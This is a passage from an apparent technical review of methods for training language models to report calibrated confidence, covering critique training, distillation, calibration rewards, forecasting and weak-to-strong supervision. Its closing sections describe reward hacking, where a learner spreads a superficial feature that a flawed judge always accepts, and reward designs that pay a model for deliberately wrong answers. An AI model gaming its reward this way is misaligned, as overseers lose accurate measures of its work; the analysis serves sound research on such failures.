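GPT-4o's accuracy of 44.5% is also surprisingly low. When Huang and colleagues tested it on the same 230 problems, it solved 63.5% of the easy variations and 41.7% of the hard ones, or 52.6% overall. They checked whether its answer was mathematically equal to the correct one, while Zong and colleagues report exact matches, which may count a correct answer as wrong if it is written differently. The prompts and the version of GPT-4o may also have differed. The gap matters because GPT-4o was nearly certain of every answer, so each percentage point of accuracy it lost added about 0.01 to its ECE. With the same confidence and an accuracy of 52.6%,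 its ECE would have been about 0.445, close to the learner's 0.432. More lenient marking could also raise or lower the learner's ECE.

### A ranking that runs backwards

Underconfidence accounted for part of the trained learner's ECE of 0.432, as it had before training, since complete certainty about every answer would have given only 0.309. The learner's AUROC was still below chance after training, at 0.328 compared with 0.683 for GPT-4o. An AUROC far below 0.5 is still informative, because anyone who knows that the ranking is backwards can reverse it. Reversing it would give the learner an AUROC of 0.726 before training, slightly higher than GPT-4o's, and 0.672 after. Training on critiques therefore made the ranking less informative, even though it raised the AUROC toward 0.5. The change of test set probably doesn't explain the difference, because the learner trained on 0% and 100% targets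 had an AUROC of 0.270 on the 230 problems.

It isn't clear why the ranking was reversed. Strict marking could contribute, if the learner was confident in correct answers that the marking rejected. How the learner was asked also mattered, since its AUROC before training was 0.380 when it stated uncertainty and 0.274 when it stated confidence. *CritiCal* treats these low values as a weakness that training partly repairs, but they may mean that the stated number wasn't measuring confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recommends checking for this before any attempt at calibration. Its screening procedure classifies each combination of model and question format as valid, indeterminate or invalid, depending on whether the stated confidence carries information about individual answers.

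### Less overconfident, or right more often?

The largest improvement in the study was on StrategyQA, where both sets of figures are consistent with the same 229 questions. The DeepSeek learner's ECE fell 8.5 points, from 0.261 to 0.176, and its accuracy rose 8.3 points, from 58.5% to 66.8%.

The learner's ECE probably fell because its accuracy rose. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. If the model is sometimes underconfident, the sum overestimates its average confidence. For this learner, the sum is 84.6% before training and 84.4% after, so its average confidence seems to have stayed about the same while its accuracy moved closer to it.

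The same calculation explains most of the advantage over numerical targets. The sums for the two kinds of numerical target are 85.3% and 84.6%, so all three kinds of training left the learner about equally confident, and critiques produced the highest accuracy. The Qwen learner's confidence hardly fell either. After critique training on mathematics, it solved 40% of the MATH-Perturb problems with an ECE of 0.588, so its average confidence was still almost 99% unless it was often underconfident.

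Critiques also improved how well the DeepSeek learner's confidence separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones on StrategyQA, raising AUROC from 0.559 before training to 0.630. But the ECE figures give little sign that the learner learned when to lower its confidence, which readers would expect from the claim that "critiques improve calibration".

Earlier work on critique training would lead one to expect an effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues, who weren't studying confidence, gave GPT-4o 50,000 questions with answers collected from the internet, had it write critiques of the answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to produce those critiques. The model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning the original model on GPT-4o's own answers to the questions raised it to only 50.4%. Shorter critiques kept most of the advantage (55.2%), so the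 gain didn't come only from training on more text.

The critiques didn't have to be very good. Wang and colleagues read 50 of them and found mistakes in about 20%, such as missed errors or correct steps marked wrong. With critiques from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, the learner still averaged 52.0%. The learner trained on GPT-4o's critiques beat GPT-4o on two competition tests, solving 20.0% of AIME 2024 against 9.3%, and 67.5% of AMC 2023 against 47.5%. Those tests are small (AIME 2024 has 30 problems), and a version of the same model that its developers trained on 2.5 million examples also beat GPT-4o on both. Across seven math and science tests, GPT-4o averaged 51.7% and the learner trained on its critiques averaged 48.1%.

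### What the critiques may have taught

Of the four ways a learner can improve on its judge, access to the answer key fits *CritiCal* best, because GPT-4o could see which of the learner's answers were wrong. The other three could also have contributed. GPT-4o's misjudgments of the learner's reasoning may have partly cancelled out over 2,000 critiques, and the learner was already better at these problems than GPT-4o.

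The transfer test complicates this account. Whether it was trained on StrategyQA or on mathematics, the DeepSeek learner got 156 MATH-Perturb answers right when it stated uncertainty and 159 when it stated confidence. Critiques of factual answers contain no algebra, so they can't have passed on mathematical knowledge from an answer key. They may have taught a general habit such as checking each step. Or the gain may have a more trivial cause, such as the trained learner more often finishing its answer in the format that the marking program expected. Counting unreadable answers before and after training would test this.

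Several other experiments would help separate these explanations. The most important is to have GPT-4o write its critiques without the reference solution. If the learner still improved, GPT-4o's own assessment would be contributing to the improvement. If the learner no longer improved, GPT-4o would have been doing little more than telling it which answers were right.

In another version, the teacher could criticize the answers without mentioning confidence. If ECE fell just as far, the comments on confidence would be unnecessary. One could also shuffle the critiques so that each is paired with the wrong answer, which keeps their style but removes their information.

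The simplest comparison needs no judge and no training. The 2,000 training answers have known outcomes, so one could use them to fit a correction curve like those for human forecasters, or to compute the learner's overall accuracy. Someone who knew only that the untrained learner solves about 65% of these problems could label every answer 65%. On the 230 test problems, that would give the trained learner an ECE of about 0.04 instead of 0.432. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, but the learner's own AUROC was below that.

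### Explanations of uncertainty

In a related experiment, *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) did test what the written explanations add. They had Mistral-7B answer each of 90,000 factual questions 100 times and grouped similar answers. The share of answers in the correct group, converted to a scale from 1 to 10, became the target confidence. GPT-4 then read one answer from each group and described, in the first person, what the learner was unsure about.

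After training, the learner wrote such descriptions itself. When asked about a shopping centre in England, for instance, it explained that the building was probably in Letchworth, founded in 1903, but might be in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920. GPT-4 supplied only the wording in this method. The confidence came from the learner's own answers and the correct solutions, so GPT-4's calibration did not affect it.

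In a second stage, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of

$$R = 1 - 2(Z - C)^2,$$

where *C* is the stated confidence and *Z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so the learner does best by stating its true chance of being right. They also tried a simpler reward of +*C* for a right answer and −*C* for a wrong one. With that reward, a learner with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6*C* − 0.4*C* = 0.2*C*, and does best by claiming 100%.

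The reported average error over six tests was 0.341 for the full method, 0.365 without reinforcement learning and 0.403 without the written explanations. Most of the improvement from the explanations came from two tests, where they also raised accuracy, from 77% to 84% and from 57% to 63%. On the other four, the explanations lowered the error by 0.024 or less.

Xu and colleagues call their error measure ECE, but these errors are not comparable with Zong and colleagues' ECE. Their measure averages the absolute difference between confidence and outcome over single answers, without grouping answers of similar confidence. A learner that is right 70% of the time and always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its error on this measure is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it always says 100% instead, its error falls to 0.30. The measure therefore rewards exaggerated confidence whenever the learner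 is right more often than not. The explanations seem to have helped the learner in some way, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they improved its calibration.

### Self-evaluation and scored practice

A learner can also get feedback on its confidence without an outside judge. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes repeatedly fine-tuning Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models to reason and to evaluate their own answers. Accuracy and calibration improved over standard methods, mainly in models with at least three billion parameters. Combining ten answers, weighted by the model's confidence, was as accurate as a majority vote over 30 answers from a model trained with STaR, an earlier self-training method. Training a model to evaluate its own answers may thus be more useful than asking it to reconsider an answer at the last minute.

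Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, gave a model feedback without changing its weights. The model played 50 rounds of a game. In each round, it answered a four-choice question about a common misconception, stated its confidence and got a score from a proper scoring rule. A right answer at 90% confidence earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned only 60 and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers then put the record of all 50 rounds in front of every new question, along with running totals that showed whether the model had been overconfident, and asked the model to think step by step.

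They tested four models on academic questions, trivia and school mathematics, using the game and the step-by-step instruction both separately and together. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average confidence if the models were never underconfident.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 94.6% |
| Game only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 90.5% |
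| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 94.4% |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 90.4% |

Most of the fall in ECE came from step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy by about 14 points while average confidence stayed almost the same. The game lowered average confidence by about four points, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and hardly changed accuracy, which is the effect feedback on confidence should have.

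The models' lower confidence did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones any better, however. Adding the game to step-by-step reasoning improved the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.166 but slightly reduced the AUROC, from 0.692 to 0.677. The models seem to have learned from their scores that they were generally too confident, but not which of their answers to doubt.

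## Experiments that take confidence from the learner's own results

In *CritiCal*, GPT-4o had access to the reference solutions, so its feedback could show the learner when an answer was wrong. But a teacher with access to the answers can also make a learner badly overconfident if the learner copies the teacher's certainty instead of learning how often its own answers are right.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues study this problem in on-policy distillation, where a learner imitates a teacher word by word. The two are the same model, but the teacher has seen a correct solution and the learner sees only the question. The learner writes its reasoning, an answer and a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". Training then moves the learner's probability for each word towards the teacher's.

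Training treats the words that state the confidence the same way. In one version, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher's copy of the solution ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher therefore predicts a number close to 1, and the learner learns to do the same, even though it won't have the solution when it is used.

### Why the teacher's certainty misleads the learner

Suppose a learner solves 60% of problems unaided and would solve 95% with a correct solution in view. Even a perfectly calibrated teacher that sees the solution would then be 95% confident, and a learner that copied this confidence would be 35 points overconfident. Proposition 3 of Zhang and colleagues is the general version of this result. The bias arises because developers select correct solutions to show the teacher. A teacher that judged the learner's own answers, both right and wrong, would not introduce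 this bias.

Proposition 2 concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's possible responses are. If *A* is the reasoning, *X* the question and *K* the privileged information, then

$$H(A \mid X, K) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; K \mid X),$$

where the last term is the amount that *K* reveals about the reasoning. If four approaches to a problem seem equally good, the entropy is 2 bits. A solution that settles which approach to take lowers it to zero. The learner then trains to be as decided as the teacher, without knowing what the teacher knows.

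Zhang and colleagues argue that the learner then reports this decisiveness as high confidence. Their proof doesn't cover that step, and a model could be sure which method to use while doubting that it will get the right answer. Separate evidence does support the loss of entropy. In the experiments of *DOPD* (2026), giving privileged information to only the teacher or only the learner helped slightly at first, but performance later fell and entropy collapsed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

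In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, distillation raised average confidence but raised accuracy more, so the gap between them shrank. This happened in all eight combinations of two models, two tasks and two distillation methods. With SDFT, for example, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on chemistry questions rose from 89.7% to 97.2%, while its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%. These results complicate the paper's claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse.

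The damage is clearer in how the model ranked its answers. In the second task, tool use, the model has to choose the right software function for a request and fill in its inputs. Before distillation, a correct answer had a 39.6% chance of getting strictly more confidence than an incorrect one. After SDFT, this fell to 8.5% because nearly every answer got almost the same confidence.

### Replacing the teacher's confidence with a success rate

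The remedy keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but changes the confidence the teacher passes on. The learner attempts each training question eight times, and a program checks the answers. If five are right, the target confidence is 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues write this number into both the learner's response and the solution that the teacher sees, then run distillation as before. The confidence comes after the reasoning, so changing it has little effect on how the learner learns to solve the problem.

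For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the results with SDFT were as follows.

| | Ordinary distillation | Success rate as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Average confidence | 99.6% | 69.9% |
| ECE | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| Brier score | 0.320 | 0.242 |

After ordinary distillation, the learner's average confidence was 32.0 points higher than its accuracy. The change brought average confidence to 0.7 points below accuracy. The learner still had an ECE of 0.228 because it was too confident about some answers and not confident enough about others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. Giving every answer a confidence of 70.6%, the learner's overall accuracy, would have produced a Brier score of 0.208, which is better than the learner's.

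These accuracies match whole numbers of right answers out of 68, which is a very small test. Even a perfectly calibrated model could easily show an ECE of around 0.1 on so few questions. The pattern across the eight combinations is better evidence. After ordinary distillation, the learner's Brier score was always worse than that of a constant forecast equal to its accuracy, but with the new targets it was better in five of the eight.

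Eight attempts seem to be about right. With four or fewer, the learner stayed overconfident, and more than eight helped little. A single attempt can only give a target of 0% or 100%, which teaches the learner to write extreme numbers. Even eight attempts give a noisy target, because if the true chance of success is 70%, the measured rate will be off by about 13 points on average. A learner that reproduced this noise instead of predicting the average would be miscalibrated by the same amount, which might explain part of the remaining error.

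The target is also set for each question rather than each answer. A learner that answers a question correctly in five of eight attempts gets a target of 62.5% whether its current response is right or wrong. So it learns which questions are hard for it, but isn't directly trained to spot its own mistakes.

The evidence that this skill carries over to other tasks is mixed. After training on tool use alone, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry, compared with 0.599 after ordinary distillation and 0.587 with no training. Training on chemistry alone barely improved its calibration on tool use, where its ECE was 0.307, compared with 0.324 with no training, and it was 95% confident while getting 65% right. Training on tool use and then on chemistry gave an ECE of 0.126 on chemistry, lower than the 0.266 from training on chemistry alone.

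Zhang and colleagues also compared their best Qwen3-8B model with twelve models from major developers on the chemistry questions. Its ECE of 0.141 was lower than that of nine of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.278, though Claude Opus 4.6 had a much lower ECE of 0.027. Most of this advantage over the nine came from training on chemistry, which the twelve had not had. Qwen3-8B trained with ordinary distillation already had an ECE of 0.157, lower than that of eight of the twelve.

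Another way to limit the damage from distillation is to change the training objective instead of the confidence target. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this and reports lower calibration error and higher accuracy.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can teach confidence from outcomes without a teacher. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a model no reason to admit that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With *Z* again for the outcome and *C* for the stated confidence, the reward is

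$$R = Z - (C - Z)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathrm{E}[R] = p^2 - (C - p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of success and negative otherwise. A model that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of $p^2$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20.

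The reward for correctness is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. SaySelf's reward has this weakness. Adding the reward for correctness removes it, because the deliberately wrong answer earns 0 and the honest 60% answer earns 0.36 on average. But with a logarithmic penalty, adding it isn't enough. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would still do better by being wrong on purpose.

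Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. With RLCR instead of the usual reward, the model's ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and its accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so it had also learned something about which answers to doubt.

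Most of this improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without this analysis.

A separate model can do nearly as well as RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR's advantage was larger on six tests outside the training domain, but its ECE there was still 0.21.

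### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

Zhang and colleagues say that RLCR's calibration comes with a severe loss of accuracy. On the chemistry questions it got 65.8% right, compared with 80.6% for self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), another distillation method. But SDPO shows the teacher successful solutions, which RLCR doesn't use. The fairer comparison is with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the reinforcement learning method that RLCR builds on, which rewards only correct answers. GRPO got 74.5% right, so the loss was about nine points instead of fifteen.

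*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found a loss on some tests. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three studies.

| Study and test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
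| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics tests | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Ma and colleagues, AIME 2024 only | 40.0% | 32.8% | 0.515 | 0.224 |
| Zhang and colleagues, chemistry | 74.5% | 65.8% | 0.169 | 0.143 |
| Zhang and colleagues, tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% | 0.304 | 0.175 |

RLCR lowered ECE in every row, but its loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to nearly nine points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and RLCR was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on three of the five mathematics tests. The two later papers also propose rival methods, and researchers often put less work into tuning the methods they want to beat. Still, RLCR probably does reduce accuracy on some tasks.

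The theory behind RLCR doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best possible model, not the path training takes. Ma and colleagues prove that accuracy and calibration can conflict during training. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer confident answers, but if those answers are right more often than its doubtful ones, this also makes it less accurate.

They give separate rewards to the reasoning, for a right answer, and to the confidence, for being close to a target. The target mixes the success rate over several attempts with the result of the attempt being scored. On the five mathematics tests, the model got 60.8% right with an ECE of 0.128. Using only the success rate as the target raised the ECE to 0.209, which suggests that the result of the individual attempt adds useful information.

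This confidence reward is flawed in theory because it uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose a model gets 60% of some group of questions right but can't tell which ones, and the target gives equal weight to its two parts. The target is then 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. The model earns the most reward on average by always saying 80%, because that matches the target more than half the time. The good ECE suggests that this did little harm in practice, but a squared penalty would have avoided the problem.

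Other changes to the reward have had mixed results. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports that adding another accuracy reward to RLCR made calibration slightly worse. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) used confidence targets based on entropy and got an ECE of 0.072 on factual questions, compared with 0.157 for a Brier reward, but the Brier reward was slightly better at ranking the answers.

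### Learning from resolved forecasts

Events settle forecasting questions, so no judge has to work out the answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, gave a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. It saw the questions in date order, and each only once so that it could not memorize the outcome. The largest training set had 10,000 market questions and 100,000 that a program had generated.

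The researchers tested the model on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model had better calibration and a better Brier score than o1, a much larger model, but it did not beat the human market on either measure. The 95% interval for its ECE runs from 0.041 to 0.082, so its calibration may have been close to the market's. The difference in Brier score between the model and the market is much larger than these calibration errors could explain, so the market's main advantage was probably in telling likely events from unlikely ones.

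GRPO compares several forecasts for the same question and normally divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. This division made the model's forecasts much more extreme. When Turtel and colleagues used it, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they left it out.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this mathematically. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives an outcome less weight the more the rewards vary when it occurs. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around 80%. Moving from 80% to 81% changes the squared error by about 0.004 if the event happens and by about 0.016 if it doesn't. The rewards therefore vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen, so the division gives the event happening four times as much relative weight. This turns odds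 of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, and training pushes the model from the correct 80% towards 94%. From there the same calculation gives a target of about 98%, and so on towards certainty. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this.

*AlphaBet* also trains the model to search for evidence, and has it forecast the same event on several dates so that one outcome can be used to train several forecasts. Ye and colleagues divide the model's shortfall into missed evidence and probabilities that didn't match the evidence it had. By swapping evidence between the original and trained models, they found that training improved both the model's search and how well its probabilities matched the evidence.

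Using a scoring rule as the reward seems to matter more than which rule is used. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several, and all of them lowered ECE on 965 held-out questions. Training with the logarithmic score gave the lowest ECE, while training with the Brier score gave the best Brier score and AUROC. The gains may extend beyond forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model on questions generated from daily news and found that its calibration also improved on other popular benchmarks.

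*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be better calibrated than larger models but forecast only slightly better. The team trained an open model, with 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters active at a time, to search the web and forecast Polymarket questions. Its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of Claude Opus 4.5 and three other commercial models with the same tools. Its Brier score was also the best of the group, at 0.254 against 0.256 for Opus.

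But none of these models beat the Brier score of 0.250 that anyone could get by always saying 50%. The researchers had hidden the market prices from the models and kept only uncertain questions, those priced between 10% and 90%. When the models could see the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215. The 31% fall in ECE is also hard to interpret, because the original model gave forecasts on only 79% of the questions and the trained model on almost all of them.

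### What replaces the judge's calibration as the limit

All of these methods derive the confidence target from outcomes, so the calibration of whoever checks the answers does not limit the learner's calibration.

The checker's mistakes still distort the measured success rate, just as a judge's mistakes distort confidence learned from verdicts, and more attempts don't correct this. Zhang and colleagues tried a less reliable check, which counted an attempt as right if it agreed with the answer of the teacher that had privileged information. With SDFT, using this check raised Qwen3-8B's ECE only from 0.266 to 0.271 on chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use. These small increases are encouraging, but the teacher still had a correct solution to work from.

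## Experiments in which the judge is weaker or often wrong

Zhang and colleagues' less reliable check still depended on a teacher that had seen a correct solution. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the 2023 paper that introduced the "performance gap recovered" metric, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied training without such a teacher. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people.

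### A small model teaches a large one

The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A small model first learned a task from correct labels on half of the data. It then labelled the other half, and a larger model trained on those labels, including the wrong ones. The ceiling was the larger model's performance when trained on correct labels.

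The larger models almost always surpassed their judges, but by very different margins. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, a GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level judge typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the smallest judges to over 40% when judge and learner were close in size. In predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, the larger models usually recovered about 10%.

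The language results could be too optimistic, because the large models may have seen similar questions with answers before the experiment. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a test with image models that had never seen a label. The judge, an old network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. A learner trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same learner trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. Training on the judge's labels therefore closed 42% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%.

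The learners also copied some of their judges' mistakes. When the judge was much smaller than the learner, the learner's accuracy often peaked during the first pass through the labels and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

Learners copied more of the judge's mistakes when those mistakes were easier to predict. When labels were flipped at random, learners could do far better than their labels. In the opposite test, Burns and colleagues wrote the judge's verdict into every question, so the learner could imitate the judge by reading it. The recovered share fell from about 20% to 0.2%. This is worrying because future models will probably be very good at predicting what their human supervisors would say.

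### Rewarding the learner for trusting itself

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the learner for being confident in its own view. If the judge gives a probability *w* that the answer is yes, the learner trains towards

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha s,$$

where *s* is 1 if the learner itself leans towards yes and 0 if it leans towards no. The weight *α* rises during training, to 0.75 for the largest learners. The cut-off between the two leanings moves so that half of the examples in each batch count as yes, which suits these tasks because about half of the correct answers are yes.

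With the smallest judge and the largest learner, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did little when the judge and learner were similar in size, and sometimes made the results worse. Even with this change, learners that could read the judge's verdict in the question recovered only about 5% of the gap on average.

Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, but their formula gives some indication of how the added term affects confidence. With *α* at 0.75, the target is always at least 75% or at most 25%. Suppose the judge assigns 60% to a true statement and the learner correctly assigns it 100%. Plain imitation would train the learner to assign 60%, 40 points too low, while the added term raises the target to 90%. But if neither has any information about a statement, and the judge assigns it 50% and the learner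 slightly more, the target becomes 87.5%.

So the added term probably helps calibration where the learner knows the answer and harms it where the learner is guessing. It also leaves a gap of 2.5 points between the two cases, compared with ten under plain imitation. A method that makes a learner more accurate than its judge can therefore make the learner's confidence less useful.

Much of the later work on weak-to-strong training has tried to explain the gain in accuracy. Lang and colleagues, for example, tried to explain it by considering learners that can't reproduce a judge's mistakes without making others. But Yao and colleagues measured calibration, and found that larger learners tended to have a higher expected calibration error (ECE).

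### Random errors in the reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner writes its own answers instead of copying the judge's labels, and the judge decides which answers earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of what happens when these decisions are wrong. They concluded that random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that the learner can exploit may ruin it.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a random share of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward and right ones did not. Gupta and Joshi report that with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when it was trained with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only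 30% of questions.

The Qwen result makes sense if right answers only have to be rewarded more often than wrong ones. With 40% of questions reversed, right answers are rewarded 60% of the time and wrong answers 40%. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a general rule for random errors. Errors slow learning if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but training makes the learner worse if the judge accepts right answers less often. The paper's programming experiments fit this rule, although wrongly accepted answers did somewhat more harm than wrongly rejected ones. The rule doesn't explain why Llama collapsed, since its judge still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones.

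Results from Qwen models on MATH-500 also call for caution. In another study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have already seen the test problems. Some of the apparent tolerance for bad judges may therefore come from what the learner already knew. Prior knowledge can't fully explain Lv and colleagues' result, because their learner did not improve when they reversed the rewards for half of the questions.

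Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared random errors with the errors of real judges. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and scored it on 90 other problems, mainly by the share of unit tests (small automatic checks) that its programs passed. In two of the experiments, a language model replaced the unit tests as the judge during training and predicted which tests each program would pass.

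| Reward during training | Runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3 | 0.487 |
| Correct test results | 4 | 0.900 |
| All results for a problem reversed 10% of the time | 6 | 0.891 |
| Each test result reversed 10% of the time | 2 | 0.854 |
| Verdicts of a 30-billion-parameter judge | 1 | 0.871 |
| Verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge | 1 | 0.704 |

At the same rate, the two kinds of random error did different amounts of damage. GRPO, the training method here, compares several attempts at the same problem. Reversing all the results for a problem reverses every comparison, so if this happens to 10% of problems, correct comparisons outnumber reversed ones nine to one. Reversing single results scrambles the ranking of attempts within each group. Training with the larger judge worked almost as well as training with correct results, and training with the smaller judge worked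 much worse, but each figure comes from a single run. Each score is also the run's best on the test problems, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

### What tolerance for noise means for confidence

These studies measure how many problems the learner solves, but not whether it can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Their rewards also ignore stated confidence, so they do nothing to discourage confident errors, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out. The title "An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough" may be fair for accuracy, but the paper's experiments don't measure calibration.

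Calibration should be much more sensitive to random errors. Suppose Lv and colleagues had also trained their learner to predict its reward and state that prediction as its confidence. With the reward reversed on a random 40% of questions, an answer that is certainly right would earn the reward only 60% of the time, and one that is certainly wrong would earn it 40% of the time. The learner's confidences would then all lie between 40% and 60%. At an accuracy of 72%, they would average about 54%, which is 18 points too low.

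A learner can stay accurate under an unreliable judge because accuracy depends only on right answers getting more reward than wrong ones, while calibration depends on how often answers are rewarded. Few experiments have measured the effect on calibration directly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, using a less reliable check raised ECE by only about 0.01, but that check was far more accurate than a judge that is wrong 40% of the time.

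### Errors that the learner can exploit

Random errors are the easy case, because the learner cannot cause them. Suppose instead that a learner solves 60% of its problems, and that the judge accepts every answer with some superficial feature, right or wrong. If 1% of answers have the feature, the judge wrongly accepts only 0.4% of all answers because of it, which someone checking the judge before training would hardly notice.

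But answers with the feature always earn the reward, while other answers earn it only 60% of the time. Training therefore makes the feature, and with it the judge's error, more common until almost every answer has the feature. This happens even if the learner doesn't understand the judge, as long as it occasionally produces the feature by chance and earns more when it does.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the learner reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct judge but ended at 0.6% with a judge that had one exploitable error. When the judge made this error only half the time the relevant feature was present, the learner did not exploit it, because the advantage was too small. Whether an error does harm therefore depends on how much the learner gains by exploiting it and how easily the learner can find it. The judge's overall error rate doesn't measure either of these.

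A systematic error that the learner can't cause does less damage. In another study in the review, the wrong answers in the answer key matched mistakes the learner tended to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong.

Plesner and colleagues' smaller judge may have had an error that the learner could exploit. The scores it gave kept rising during training while the learner's real score fell from 0.704 to 0.652. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the tests that programs would pass, but the smaller judge was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. Plesner and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the learner exploited the judge, partly because each judge saw only its own learner's programs.

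Exploiting the judge would leave the learner very badly calibrated. If the judge accepts everything the learner writes, a learner that fits its confidence to the verdicts will claim to be certain every time. Its ECE would be near zero when measured with the same judge, but about 0.99 when measured against the truth if its accuracy were 0.6%.

Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The conclusion that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate follows from how reinforcement learning works, but it is less certain how often learners discover such errors outside these settings.

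### Judges that prefer confident answers

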